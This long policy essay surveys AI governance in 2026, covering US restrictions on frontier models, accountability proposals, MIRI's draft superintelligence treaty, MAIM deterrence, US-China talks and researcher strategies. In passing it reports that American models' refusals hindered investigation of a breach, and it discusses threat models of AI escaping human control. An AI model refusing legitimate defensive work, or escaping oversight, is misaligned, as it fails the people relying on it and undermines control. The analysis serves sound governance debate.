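| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring | The White House asks Anthropic not to expand access to its model Mythos |
| 2 June | President Trump orders officials to design a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
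| 26 June | Some American organisations regain access to Mythos 5, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad release of GPT-5.6 |

The spring request had no legal force. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* blamed legislators for failing to set rules in time, and noted that Anthropic could in theory have refused. Anthropic's main reason to comply was fear of worsening its already poor relationship with the government.

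The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), made the head of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models to cover, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers could choose to give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The order said that nothing in that section of it authorised a mandatory licence.

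Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls instead. Its letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. and did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban on access by foreign nationals also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

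The government had apparently learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against helping hackers. Anthropic replied that the technique had uncovered only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A White House official said export controls were a last resort after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate.

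Some people suspected that officials were instead punishing Anthropic because they disliked it, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The administration was already in court over its attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after a dispute about military uses of the company's AI. This explanation looks less complete given how officials treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from that treatment that the whole industry faced a new policy and Anthropic had not been singled out. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also been discussing the model with officials since before the June shutdown.

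OpenAI had expected to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, but not to start with only about 20 partners and need government approval for each, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

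The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare) that outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether a company could share a model with a foreign government. He had argued earlier, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. In effect, the government was deciding which companies could release which models, and when.

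### What the shutdown proves

The American government cut off hundreds of millions of people's access to a leading model in one evening, without a new law. The company complied while publicly disagreeing, and its biggest rival then also accepted limits. These events are evidence that governments can control AI companies.

The order does not show, however, that the same officials would stop a model because it might escape human control. It stopped people from using the models, but it did not stop Anthropic from training better ones. Officials were also worried about hackers and foreigners rather than misalignment. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

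In this episode, the government also used its power without rules, and nobody outside it could tell what evidence justified the order or what another company should do to avoid one. Conner describes how a president could exploit this by secretly giving his own party early access to a new model before an election, or by holding back one company's release while approving that of a rival in which his family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but a secret process would make it hard to find out.

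Secrecy may also reduce safety. Five senators warned in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) that customers who fear sudden shutdowns may switch to Chinese models. They reported that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order. If they are right, an arbitrary restriction at home can strengthen foreign developers that the government can't restrain.

Several proposals would keep the government's power to restrict models but make it accountable. The Atlantic Council article proposes that the government publish its criteria for restricting a model and require a written finding from its AI evaluators. Officials would have to notify Congress within 48 hours, and an emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless they had new evidence. Conner would add court review and perhaps a congressional override.

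These limits are sensible, with one exception. The Atlantic Council article would also require officials to show "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending public access, and by then it could be too late to stop a model that had escaped. Mowshowitz would instead let officials stop the model first, with a quick court challenge afterwards. This suits a danger that might be irreversible, and a short time limit would reduce the damage from a bad order. But a hostile president could still take a rival's product off the market for a few weeks, which may be a heavy penalty in this industry.

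Others see the June order as a useful beginning. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that although the order disclaims any licensing power, it creates a government test for when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need. That may be true, but the test is classified, so it does little to reassure anyone who doubts the people running it.

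### When governments want the technology for themselves

A government may also respond to a warning by trying to get the dangerous technology first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, which warned that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The American bomb project followed. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project went on. Joseph Rotblat left the project that winter after learning this, but hardly any of his colleagues did. The next summer Szilard petitioned the president not to use the weapon hastily.

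In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) predicts that if safety campaigners convince Washington that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, Washington will fund the research for military purposes rather than regulate AI to a halt. He says it has done this with every powerful new technology in the past hundred years. He expects the same researchers to carry on the same work in military laboratories.

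Landau-Taylor's main evidence is the campaigners' past effect on the industry. One of DeepMind's first investors met its founder at an event run by the organisation that became MIRI. OpenAI's founders drew on Yudkowsky's arguments about how powerful AI could become, and people who left OpenAI over safety concerns set up Anthropic. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement whether raising awareness might speed up AI, and that both agreed it might but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh this.

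This is a fair criticism of the movement's record, but it does not show how much difference the movement made, since companies had plenty of commercial reasons to invest in AI once it began to work. The claim about the past century is also too strong. The American government gave up biological weapons in 1969, and it responded to scientists' warnings about recombinant DNA with safety rules for research. Both cases suggest that a government's reaction depends partly on whether it sees a weapon it needs. Campaigners who describe superintelligence as a decisive advantage that might go wrong therefore take a bigger risk than those who describe it as something nobody could control.

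Landau-Taylor also doubts that delay would help. He thinks American institutions are getting worse, so the government might be less competent if advanced AI arrives later, and he would rather improve institutions than slow AI down. Someone in a forum discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* replied that slower progress leaves more time to learn from failures that do damage without killing everyone. Governments would only have to notice and fix specific mistakes for this to work, not become wiser in general. Landau-Taylor's advice also rested on his view that there was no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. Rebuilding institutions would probably take decades, and few people who expect superintelligence within a few years would think there was time.

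Events since his essay partly support him. Google, OpenAI and xAI have all agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI on classified work for any lawful purpose, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company insisted on safeguards for military use. But the government has bought AI from private companies instead of taking over their research.

### One national project

Some people think the US government should take over the development of advanced AI. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to build AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner had argued earlier that year that a start-up could not protect superintelligence from foreign spies, and that it was safer under a government's chain of command than under the head of a private company. A single project would also end the race between American companies, which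 could then spend more time on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race shows how much that last benefit depends on what the merger does to relations with China. The model uses "enmity" to measure how much teams mind losing to each other. When nobody knows how capable anyone is, five companies with an enmity of 0.4 take exactly as much care as two governments with an enmity of 1. So going from five teams to two gains nothing if enmity between states is two and a half times as high as enmity between companies.

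Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, made perhaps the most careful case against centralising Western AGI development in their 2024 essay *Should there be just one western AGI project?* They were unsure whether a single project would reduce racing overall, since it might alarm China, or whether it would be more secure, since it would be a more tempting target. But they thought it would clearly concentrate power, because whoever controlled it would have the strongest AI in the West and no domestic competitor able to resist. Katzke and Futerman's objection that such a project raises the risk of war also applies, because a rival might try to sabotage it.

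Outsiders would also learn less from a secret project. OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the July breach, and Coxon could tell the public why he was leaving Anthropic. In a classified programme, an employee who did what Coxon did might go to prison. The June shutdown also makes it hard to assume that the officials in charge would explain their decisions.

Kokotajlo's most ambitious proposal would spread control more widely by moving all AGI research to a single United Nations project, where many countries could see the work, bring their own experts and vote on each major training run. This would address the fear that one government would own superintelligence, but it would require a far more demanding agreement than any states have yet made about AI.

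### Preparing for harm instead of restricting AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would avoid much of this by not trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be large but to spread over decades, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. That would give people time to adapt, as they did with earlier technologies.

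"AI as Normal Technology" opposes restricting who may build powerful models, partly because training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would need more and more surveillance. It also argues that such restrictions make society brittle. If everyone relies on a few companies to keep dangerous models locked up, one leak or bad decision could do great damage, and nobody else will have prepared for it. The paper favors resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures such as reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, strengthening computer security and helping defenders use AI.

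Events in 2026 give this argument some support. According to the five senators' letter, the company that OpenAI's models attacked had to investigate the breach with a Chinese model because American frontier models kept refusing to help. Safeguards meant to stop hackers therefore hindered the investigation of an attack. Trump's June order contains measures that fit Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, including a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws and help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. None of these measures requires the power to block a model, so they create less power for officials to abuse or companies to capture.

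The same events cast doubt on the assumption that there will be time. Amodei complains that political institutions lag behind AI, but so do hospitals and utilities, which are slow to replace their computer systems. Slow adoption in the wider economy does little to protect anyone from a dangerous system inside the company that built it.

Resilience also works best when each failure is small enough to survive. Better software and faster repairs may be enough against criminals who use AI, but not against a misaligned superintelligence that could defeat the defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a system is unlikely to arrive in the way critics fear, and that people can keep control of AI through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. Their view is a good reason to reject a halt, but people who don't share it can still support most of their programme, since both it and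 Kokotajlo's minimum proposal rely on making companies disclose more about what their systems do.

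## What an international agreement would contain, and how far states have come

National laws can't hold back a foreign rival, so people who want a halt usually want a treaty as well. Few have tried to write one. The most detailed attempt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, one of whose members co-wrote the 2024 review of verification methods. It contains fifteen articles, with the reasoning and precedents behind them. The team describes the draft's numbers as guesses that would need further study.

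### What the draft would ban

Members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the draft relies on limits on things inspectors can measure. Any unauthorised work beyond those limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

| Activity | Rule under the draft |
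|---|---|
| New training runs above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of existing models, above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors on site approve, and only with listed techniques |
| Training runs below 10²² operations | Unrestricted |
| Clusters more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) | Owners must move them to declared, monitored sites within 120 days |
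| Running existing models | Allowed, with monitoring of large clusters |

Sixteen H100s running at full speed for a week perform about 10²² operations, so hobbyists would be unlikely to cross the lower threshold by accident. Someone secretly using the largest cluster allowed without monitoring would need nearly two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

The ban Scher and colleagues propose would start at a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's strictest duties and a hundredth of California's threshold. They set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models but could not train them much further.

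A fixed limit on compute would not work for long on its own. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in four years could match one that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today. The draft would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

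The research limits are the most intrusive part of the draft. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work in the restricted fields, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, but they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. One American precedent is a 1946 law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret even if a private citizen works it out. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that violates freedom of speech.

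Part of the draft may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research, so governments could let people run existing models and concentrate on preventing the training of new ones. They warned that once models could do much of the work of AI development, an agreement would also have to control how people run them, which would mean more invasive monitoring. By June 2026 Amodei was writing that models produced most of the code at major AI companies. States would therefore probably need a stricter agreement than this one in 2027.

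### Who would enforce it

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would decide only by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and its head could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Scher and colleagues want every country to take part eventually. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions. Countries that joined would also give up a good deal. For example, a French or Indian company would normally need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors to train a medium-sized model.

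The consensus rule makes the agreement hard to enforce between the two founders. If the United States suspected that China had a secret data centre, it could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. But China could veto the inspection and block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The council would be more useful against smaller countries, which have no veto.

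If the council were deadlocked, the United States could still use its own intelligence and, as a last resort, take what the draft calls Protective Actions. A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was over, and the council would review the action. Other members would agree in advance not to treat a justified attack as aggression.

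This puts something like Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal into treaty language. Scher and colleagues point out that states already carry out such strikes, as when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and it is much harder to believe that a nuclear power would keep a promise not to retaliate after losing a data centre.

Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. They also acknowledge that the agreement would give up some of AI's benefits and the American lead, might expose secrets and could help authoritarian governments. They expect leaders to accept these drawbacks once they understand the danger, and the proposal depends on that expectation. For the meantime, they sketch a six-stage path from joint declarations to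 the full agreement and eventually to the safe development of superintelligence, which they present as a hypothetical and not a recommendation.

### When it would end

The MIRI draft has no end date. It suggests that governments might lift the limits after researchers had been solving alignment problems for years, experts agreed that the researchers' methods worked, and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed carefully. But the council would have to agree to lift them, so either founder could keep the limits in place.

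*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how states might decide to end such an agreement. It surveys treaties on subjects from nuclear missiles to the ozone layer and finds that none has specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mainly cover how a member can leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

The obvious criteria for ending the limits all have weaknesses. If the limits ended on a fixed date, developers could spend the preceding months getting ready to race. If they ended after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep them could cause an accident, and the safe use of weaker models would be poor evidence that stronger ones were safe. A panel of experts might judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its verdict, especially if they were worried about different dangers.

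Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit on compute, and the members would decide whether to accept them. If they could not agree within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire.

Under the MIRI draft, a government that wants to resume development has to persuade the other founder. Finke's plan would lapse after five years, so a government that wants restraint to continue has to do the persuading, and one that intends to race could stall the negotiations until the deadline. But leaders may be much more willing to sign an agreement that lapses than one they might never get out of.

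The proposals also differ on how much notice a departing member should give. Finke suggests four months, about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Scher and colleagues worry more that a member would leave to race. They propose twelve months, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. They found no clear precedent for such a strict condition, and a great power determined to leave might ignore it.

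### Deterrence instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states could restrain each other without a treaty, by threatening sabotage. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

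Suppose a government sees that its rival is close to superintelligence. The rival could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Either way, the government has a strong reason to stop the project. It could start by spying, then pressure an insider to corrupt the training data or hack the cooling system, and eventually fire missiles at the data centre. A rival that expects this has less reason to rush to build superintelligence.

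This answers Ash's point that a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. That country would strike before its rival had finished.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that deterrence could work without "lengthy treaty negotiations". Each side only has to believe that the other could find a threatening project and would attack it, so neither has to trust the other's promises. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend, and they estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual. They expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and because nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. Recent verification trials have made that last claim less certain than it was in early 2025.

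The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, while a bid for superintelligence may look much like ordinary business. Suppose that 5 out of 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that spies correctly flag 90 per cent of those and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the others. On these invented numbers, they would flag about 14 projects, of which 9 or 10 would be harmless. A government that attacked every flagged project might soon be at war, but if it waited for certainty it might act too late, particularly if recursive self-improvement took only weeks.

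Secret sabotage may not deter anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable, which would help saboteurs hide their work. But a rival that doesn't know about an attack won't learn to hold back, and one whose training run fails by chance may blame a foreign enemy. Open attacks would make the threat clearer, but they would damage valuable property in a nuclear-armed country. If an American president doubts that Beijing would risk a war over a training run, the threat won't restrain him.

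The threat of sabotage also does little to restrain rivals that advance together. Each might tolerate the other's progress as long as it could keep up, while the risk from misalignment grew in both countries. Leaders who took that risk seriously might attack to prevent it, but they would also have good reason to negotiate. American companies have kept building stronger models since *Superintelligence Strategy* was published, so if the standoff exists, it has not yet stopped them.

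Deterrence would also need a good deal of cooperation. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make clear how they would escalate, agree not to fortify their data centres, and allow inspections so that ordinary AI services don't become targets. They do not intend the standoff to last for decades and see the threat of attack as leverage to get inspections. The MIRI draft also relies on sabotage and military force as a last resort. The main disagreement is over whether states should negotiate limits first or let the threat of attack hold rivals back.

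### The talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments have adopted neither plan, but they have begun to talk. In 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, though little further cooperation followed. When Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Bessent promised a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

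On 20 September Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. Bessent also wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, which might include "uncontrollable agents", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

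Xi visited the White House later that week, and the two leaders agreed to set up both the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, so the dialogue need not be about AI that surpasses humans.

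In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of AI, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the upcoming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. That version might let an AI system choose targets by itself once a person had started the operation.

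VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

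The details matter because a commander can formally approve every decision while doing whatever the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that this could happen under the pressure of war unless governments define which decisions humans must make. Even a precise rule would apply only to the military use of AI, so a country could follow it and still train a superintelligence.

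It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. News reports of the summit describe no separate session or document from one. The two governments also disagreed about when the dialogue began. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place during the September trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), while the American government described the November session as the first. The dialogue may have continued within the trade talks or at the summit, but neither government has announced a result beyond the understanding on military decisions.

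### What leaders say about slowing down

Neither government has agreed to slow AI development. In September, after agreeing to the incident channel, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and anything that would "control or stifle" it, though he also called for care.

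That same week, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The statements are compatible if he wants national rules but no international body with power over American companies. In that case, he would reject a treaty like the MIRI draft even if he became more worried about AI.

On 8 September Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not. Less than two weeks later he said that AI companies were responsible for incidents such as the Hugging Face breach and "can slow down anytime they want to". But the companies give much the same reason for continuing, that their competitors would carry on. It is hard to see why he accepts this reason for the United States but rejects it for a single company.

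The Chinese government has spoken of promoting AI's development and managing its risks together, and its statements about these talks contain no offer to slow down. As with nuclear weapons, China may object to any limit that would keep it behind. Its foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" in September but said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The MIRI draft gives that role to Washington and Beijing. China might still prefer the draft in practice, because it would give China a veto shared only with the United States.

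Competition over chips continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with the competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

### Efforts by other countries

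Other governments have tried to bring more countries into an agreement. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). But he can't make governments accept such a framework.

Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings of serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call can't settle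 the rivalry between the two leading countries, since neither signed, but it may help establish what counts as an incident and how quickly companies should report one.

Governments have made more formal progress on autonomous weapons. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement and that Russia has also resisted binding rules. The rules would not cover the training of frontier models. If talks on limiting frontier AI started now and took as long to reach this stage, governments would begin writing a text in 2039.

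### First steps or a substitute

MIRI's stages give a rough measure of how far the United States and China have come. The table omits the last two stages, which cover what the world would do after an agreement took effect.

| Stage | What it would include | What the two governments had agreed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declarations | A joint statement by the two leaders, and a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | A spoken understanding on human involvement in military decisions |
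| 2. Communication | Secure channels, yearly confidential reports on powerful systems, and advance notice of large training runs | A channel for incidents, and plans to exchange testing methods |
| 3. Preparation for limits | Negotiations on banning large training runs, and trials of verification | Nothing announced |
| 4. Full agreement | Verified limits on training, chips and research | Nothing announced |

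The two governments have agreed on parts of the first two stages, which involve talking and warning, but not on anything that would prevent either of them from training whatever model it likes.

Optimists can reply that arms control has often begun this way. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. Talks can also change the incentives to race. If American and Chinese officials learn that they both fear uncontrollable agents, each has more reason to expect the other to keep to a limit. By that standard, 2026 was a good year, since the two countries went from almost no cooperation on AI to an incident channel in about four months.

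The comparison has two problems. The first limits on missiles came nine years after the hotline, and a similar delay would put limits on AI in 2035, long after the date by which Amodei expects his "country of geniuses". A hotline that preceded a treaty is also easier to remember than channels that achieved nothing. China and the United States already had a telephone link between their defence ministries when American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, but China's defence minister declined to take the call.

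On a pessimistic reading, the talks are a substitute for restraint. Officials can point to a dialogue when voters ask what they are doing about AI, and carry on competing. An incident channel might encourage them to take more risks if they think it will help them contain the consequences. The talks left out chip controls, the subject on which each side could most easily hurt the other, and the only new agreement from Shenzhen may require only what the two armed forces were already doing.

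The evidence so far is consistent with governments working towards limits and with governments only wanting to look responsible, because both would probably begin with easy steps. A better test would be whether they take a step that reveals something useful to the other side, such as giving advance notice of large training runs or letting each other's experts test a monitoring method at one data centre. Neither step would slow development much, but each would expose a little about a country's capabilities, which a government that only wanted to look responsible would have no reason to accept.

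Governments depend on companies to tell them about incidents, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Unless both countries require companies to report quickly, the incident channel may carry only news that is already public.

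## What researchers do when they expect little from governments

Incident channels and disclosure laws leave most decisions about frontier AI to the companies that build it. Researchers who expect nothing stronger from governments in time have made very different plans. Some try to build safe AI before anyone builds an unsafe kind. Some join a leading company, while others quit one in protest. MIRI took up policy work because everything else looked worse, although it thought the work would probably fail. Besides doubt about governments, these choices depend on how hard people think alignment is and whether they think another careful competitor makes the race safer or only faster.

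### Building safe AI first

Until 2023, MIRI spent most of its time on alignment research and on reaching people who might do it. It later explained that it had put much more hope in a technical way of stopping dangerous AI from spreading because an international ban had looked very hard to negotiate and enforce.

Under this plan, solving alignment is not enough. If a careful team builds a safe system and a careless team builds an unsafe one a year later, the careful team has gained the world only a year. The careful team would therefore also have to use its AI to stop everyone else from building unsafe AI. People around MIRI called this a pivotal act. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes it in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* as "a single, large world-changing act" that is enough to put humanity on a safer path. Yudkowsky's usual example in 2022 was an AI that destroys all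 the world's graphics processors, the chips on which developers train AI. He used the example to show how drastic the act would have to be, and did not propose doing it.

Critch had argued in an earlier post that even intending a pivotal act does harm. For example, if word gets out that a company plans to disable everyone else's chips, its rivals have a reason to hurry, and governments have a reason to seize or sabotage its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues' deterrence proposal relies on governments reacting this way. A company that plans a pivotal act because it expects no cooperation therefore gives everyone else a good reason not to cooperate.

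Critch would rather reach the same result through many acts by many people and institutions. He grants that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more feasible and would not require anyone to take such extreme risks. Yudkowsky disagreed. According to one reader's summary of the argument under Critch's post, Yudkowsky thought any pivotal act would be politically unacceptable, including Critch's own example, an "AI immune system".

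If Yudkowsky was right, ordinary politics could not produce a safe outcome, and the only hope was drastic action by a few people. His view was partly a forecast of how politicians and the public would behave, and MIRI began to revise that forecast within a year.

### MIRI's turn to policy

By then MIRI had also lost confidence in its research. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the programme MIRI had started three years earlier had largely failed, and the organisation spent much of the next two years looking for a better plan.

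In 2023 OpenAI's newest models impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, which made it seem more plausible that someone could build a dangerous system with few further discoveries. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers expected AGI in under ten years. Politicians and the public were more receptive to the warnings than MIRI had predicted. Yudkowsky's article was the most-visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the participants how likely they thought doomsday was.

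MIRI became more pessimistic about alignment and somewhat less pessimistic about governments. When it announced in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, it still thought policy work was very unlikely to save anyone, though every other plan it knew of looked even less likely to.

This kind of change can happen even as a researcher loses hope overall. For illustration, suppose she gives technical work a 5 per cent chance of preventing disaster and policy work a 1 per cent chance. After a bad year for alignment and a good one for politics, she revises these figures to 1 per cent and 2 per cent. She should now consider moving to policy, although her total hope has roughly halved.

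MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood it far better. If governments lacked the will for that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to later shut down a dangerous project or the whole field. It thought this could be valuable if a serious accident changed politicians' minds. Its 2025 draft treaty resulted from the same change of strategy.

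Soares and Yudkowsky also proposed an unusual use for the delay, which was to make some people much more intelligent, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to them. Several readers replied that this would take decades. A halt that long would be much harder for governments to maintain than one that gave today's researchers a few extra years.

Some sympathetic readers thought MIRI was giving up on research too early. One estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was unsolvable. Another expected MIRI to gain little political influence but to discourage people from technical work. Someone inside MIRI also thought research was still what it did best, and expected persuading the companies' decision-makers to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years.

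Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, objected that if this civilisation can't tell real alignment work from bogus work, as Yudkowsky had said, then politicians can't tell that Yudkowsky is right either. Dai added that if alignment seemed to go well for a few years, whether or not the progress was real, MIRI might lose the credibility it needed to warn about anything else. MIRI's side replied that politicians don't have to judge how hard the problem is. They can find out that it is unsolved, that researchers disagree about how to solve it, and that most leaders in the field see a serious chance of not solving it in time. This is a good argument for caution, but a politician might want more than expert disagreement before agreeing to a halt of several decades.

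### Careful people at the front

Other researchers share MIRI's old doubts about governments but are more hopeful about alignment, and many of them work at the companies that build frontier AI. They reason that if someone will build advanced AI anyway, careful people should be among the leading developers. At these companies, they can study the newest models, set an example for competitors and take part in decisions about whether to release a model.

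*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives Anthropic's version of this argument. Amodei writes that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has tried to show that a careful company can also succeed commercially, so that others compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

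The main objection is that the careful company adds another competitor, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model an extra team usually makes all the teams less careful. Suppose the chance of disaster would be 50 per cent without the careful company. If it joins, it has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, and its system would carry a 20 per cent risk. Joining then makes the world safer only if the risk from a rival's system, after the added competition, is below 65 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, but the reply that "someone will build it anyway" doesn't answer the objection, because joining could still affect how fast and how carelessly the others build it.

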